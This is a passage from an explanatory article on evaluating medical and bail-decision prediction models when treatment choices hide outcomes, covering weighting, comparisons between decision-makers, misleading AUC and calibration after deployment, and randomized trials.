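The untreated-risk model did slightly worse on the usual score and better on the three scores that estimate performance without statins, as expected if the departure was justified. It was also better calibrated for people without statins, whose risk the ordinary model generally underestimated. But the differences are small compared with the uncertainty in each score. The three estimation methods also differed substantially, although they should agree if their assumptions hold. Boyer and colleagues suspect that at least one of the supporting models was wrong. The combined method is the safest of the three because it needs only one of its two supporting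 models to be right.

Treatment can also begin partway through the period a model covers. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, handle this by ending a patient's follow-up when treatment starts and giving more weight to similar patients who remain untreated. If a quarter of similar patients start treatment in the first year and a third of the rest in the second, half remain untreated after two years, so each of them counts twice.

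In Keogh and van Geloven's simulations, the method correctly showed that a model was well calibrated, while using only the untreated patients made the same model look badly calibrated. When they deliberately violated the method's assumptions, its results were biased, but in 58 of 64 comparisons the bias was smaller than with the simpler approach.

They applied the method to 43,190 people on the American waiting list for a liver. The model predicted that 54.1% would die or become too ill for a transplant within three years if they never received one, compared with 11.7% if they received one immediately. The estimated rates were close to these predictions on average. But the model was much better at ranking patients by their risk without a transplant (0.749 on a measure like AUC) than by their risk with one (0.561). A hospital would need good predictions of both risks to choose patients by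 how much a transplant would help them.

Such checks have been rare. Keogh and van Geloven cite a review of 13 studies that predicted outcomes under a chosen treatment. None of the 13 assessed how well its predictions performed.

### Using differences between decision-makers

Some people make stricter decisions than others, and comparing their decisions can reveal outcomes that are missing from a single decision-maker's records. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses these differences in strictness to evaluate predictive models against human decisions. Its method, contraction, can work even when the decision-makers know things that aren't in the data.

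Suppose a court assigns 1,000 similar defendants at random to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 900 and the strict judge releases 700, of whom 98 miss their court date. An analyst takes the lenient judge's 900 and uses a model to remove the 200 with the highest predicted risk. The court knows how the remaining 700 behaved because the lenient judge released them all. If 90 of them missed their date, combining the lenient judge's decisions with the model led to fewer missed dates than the strict judge's decisions, with the same number of releases. The analyst can repeat this with an edited model and compare the results.

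The comparison can only make a lenient judge's decisions stricter, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the same problem while advising a small-loans company as a graduate student. Repayment records showed who was right when the model would have refused someone a loan officer had approved, but there was no loan to check when the model would have approved someone the officer had refused.

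The asthma edit is easier to evaluate because it admits more patients. If some doctors send home more asthma patients than others do, their records show what happened to patients whom the edited model would have admitted. But the method needs enough such patients, and it can still leave the gap that De-Arteaga and colleagues described, where everyone makes the same choice. If every doctor admits patients having a severe asthma attack, comparing doctors can't show how those patients would do at home.

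*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used bail decisions to test whether machine learning can improve human decisions, and faced the same gap in the data. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) later built on this approach to study what happens when judges overrule an algorithm. It compared judges with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge wouldn't look more accurate just for being stricter. It found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of these judges' choices were no better than random.

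This finding is a reason to be careful about relying on individual review instead of editing the model. A hospital that leaves the asthma pattern in its model and trusts doctors to notice the problem may get inconsistent results. But the finding may not carry over to doctors, because the judges were making general judgments about people, whereas a doctor reviewing asthma patients would be looking for one known fault.

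### Why the score can mislead after deployment

Once a hospital starts using a model, it can compare the predictions with what happens to new patients, but the model also influences who gets treated and so changes those outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that AUC can rise when using a model harms patients and fall when it helps them.

This version of their radiotherapy example, described earlier, uses invented numbers. Of 200 cancer patients, 100 have slow-growing tumors and 100 have fast-growing ones, and all receive radiotherapy. Six months later, 60 patients with slow-growing tumors and 40 with fast-growing ones are alive. A model learns these rates, and the center then treats only patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 50%. Of the next 100 patients with fast-growing tumors, who therefore go without radiotherapy, only 20 survive. The policy has led to 20 more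 deaths, but the model's AUC has risen from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

AUC can fall when doctors use a model to protect people at high risk. Suppose two equally large groups have a 20% and a 5% risk of a heart attack without treatment. Doctors treat the high-risk group, and its risk falls to 8%. This prevents 12 heart attacks per 100 people treated, but AUC falls from 0.67 to 0.56. A hospital that judged the model by AUC might withdraw it.

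Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in eight situations:

| What the model predicts and whom doctors treat | Who received treatment before | If AUC rises, the model was | If AUC falls, the model was |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad outcome; treat people at high risk | Nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |
| A bad outcome; treat people at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
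| A good outcome; treat people likely to do well | Nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| A good outcome; treat people likely to do well | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

They also prove that some of these situations can't arise if treatment helps every group. In that case, treating people at high risk always lowers AUC, whether the model extends treatment to people who need it or takes it away from others, while treating those most likely to do well never lowers it. Either way, one can't tell from the direction of the change whether patients benefited without knowing who received treatment before.

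The pneumonia model belongs in the second row of the table, since all the patients in its data were in hospital. Suppose that 100 asthma patients have a 5% risk of death in hospital and 900 other patients have a 10% risk. The unedited model sends the asthma patients home, where 20% die. AUC falls from 0.53 to 0.45, so monitoring would reveal the harm, but only after about 15 additional deaths. If an edited model keeps everyone in hospital, the recorded death rates stay the same, and its predictions for asthma patients still look too high. Monitoring accuracy therefore can't show the deaths that the edit prevented.

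### Good calibration can mean that nothing changed

Checking calibration would have exposed the radiotherapy problem, because the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumors would survive and only 20% did. But calibration would also get worse if using a model saved lives, as in the heart attack example, where people with a predicted risk of 20% turned out to have a risk of 8%.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, deploying it did not change outcomes. The model gives each group the same prediction both times, so if that prediction matches the group's outcomes under both the old and new treatment policies, those outcomes must be the same. Each group's treatment therefore either stayed the same or changed without any effect. A hospital should expect some predictions to become wrong if using the model saves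 lives.

These results assume one treatment, one outcome and one feature with two possible values, such as fast or slow tumor growth. They also assume that doctors treat either everyone or nobody before deployment and follow the model's threshold exactly afterwards, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Real hospitals treat some patients and not others, and their models use many inputs, so the table of eight cases is a poor tool for judging an actual deployment. It is mainly useful for disproving the rule that a higher AUC after deployment is a good sign. The researchers also ran calculations with a range of plausible treatment effects and found harmful models with a rising AUC without making any extreme assumptions.

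Monitoring deaths is better than monitoring accuracy, but deaths may change for reasons other than the new policy, such as a new drug or a mild winter. A comparison group that the policy doesn't affect can help separate its effect from these other causes, as in the study of corrected waiting times for kidney transplants. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomized trial the best test. Researchers randomly choose which doctors or other caregivers get access to the model, then compare the average outcomes of patients in the two groups.

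### Randomized trials of decisions

The most detailed trial of this kind took place in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) calls it the first real-world field experiment to give a judge an algorithm's risk scores in randomly selected cases. The algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and nine facts about criminal history to score an arrested person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime or committing a violent one. A separate formula turns the scores into a recommendation to require cash bail or to release the person without a deposit.

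Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyzed interim data on 1,891 first arrests from the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* Seeing the recommendation modestly increased how often judges' decisions matched it, from 69.9% to 75.5% of cases. They found no significant change in the share of mistaken decisions.

Mistakes were hard to count because outcomes were missing for people given cash bail, but randomization solves part of this problem. Cases are randomly assigned to come with or without a score, so both sets should contain the same share of people who would behave well if released. If more of these people go free in one set, correspondingly fewer must have been given cash bail unnecessarily.

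Suppose that, in 1,000 cases without a score, the judge releases 740 people, of whom 140 commit a crime. In 1,000 cases with a score, the judge releases 780, of whom 150 commit a crime. The number released who commit no crime rises from 600 to 630, so the score has led to 30 fewer unnecessary bail orders and ten more releases that end in a crime. That is 20 fewer mistakes in total, but the score still makes decisions worse if one crime matters more than three unnecessary bail orders. Researchers can calculate the difference in mistakes without knowing the total number in either set of cases.

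The trial data can also be used to evaluate rules that nobody used. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the court had always followed the algorithm. For violent crime, the algorithm would have made significantly more mistakes than the judge, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have committed no violent crime. A language model of the time also did worse than the judge.

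These estimates are ranges because the outcome is unknown whenever the judge required bail and the algorithm would have released the person. That happened in 9.4% of cases without a score. If both kinds of mistake count equally, those cases alone would make the range for the difference in mistakes 18.8 percentage points wide, by a formula in D'Amour's commentary. Combining both halves of the trial can narrow that range.

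A hospital could use the same approach to assess an edited model with data from a trial of the unedited one. If a patient went home when the edited model would have admitted them, the trial data show what happened to them at home. But those records exist only if the unedited model or the doctors sent asthma patients home, which is the harm the edit is meant to prevent.

The court trial also shows why better predictions may not lead to better decisions. The judge went against the recommendation in about a quarter of cases even after seeing it. If doctors already ignore a model's low risk scores for asthma patients, correcting those scores will barely change their decisions.

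### Has anyone compared an edited model with the original?

None of the trials discussed so far compared decisions made with the edited and unedited versions of a model. A search of PubMed, the main index of medical research, finds no published results from the hospital study that Wang and colleagues planned for their edited sepsis model. Even that study, as they described it, would have followed one model over time without a randomized comparison.

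The size of a trial would depend on how much the two models' decisions affect patients. If 5% of asthma patients die in hospital and 20% would die at home, a trial with about 73 asthma patients in each half would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only 7% would die at home, it would need about 2,200 in each half. At one asthma patient per ten pneumonia patients, that larger trial would have to recruit about 44,000 people, and more if it randomized whole hospitals instead of individual patients.

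The smaller trial would be harder to justify, because it would be enough only if the unedited model were very dangerous, and few doctors who suspected this would let it send asthma patients home.
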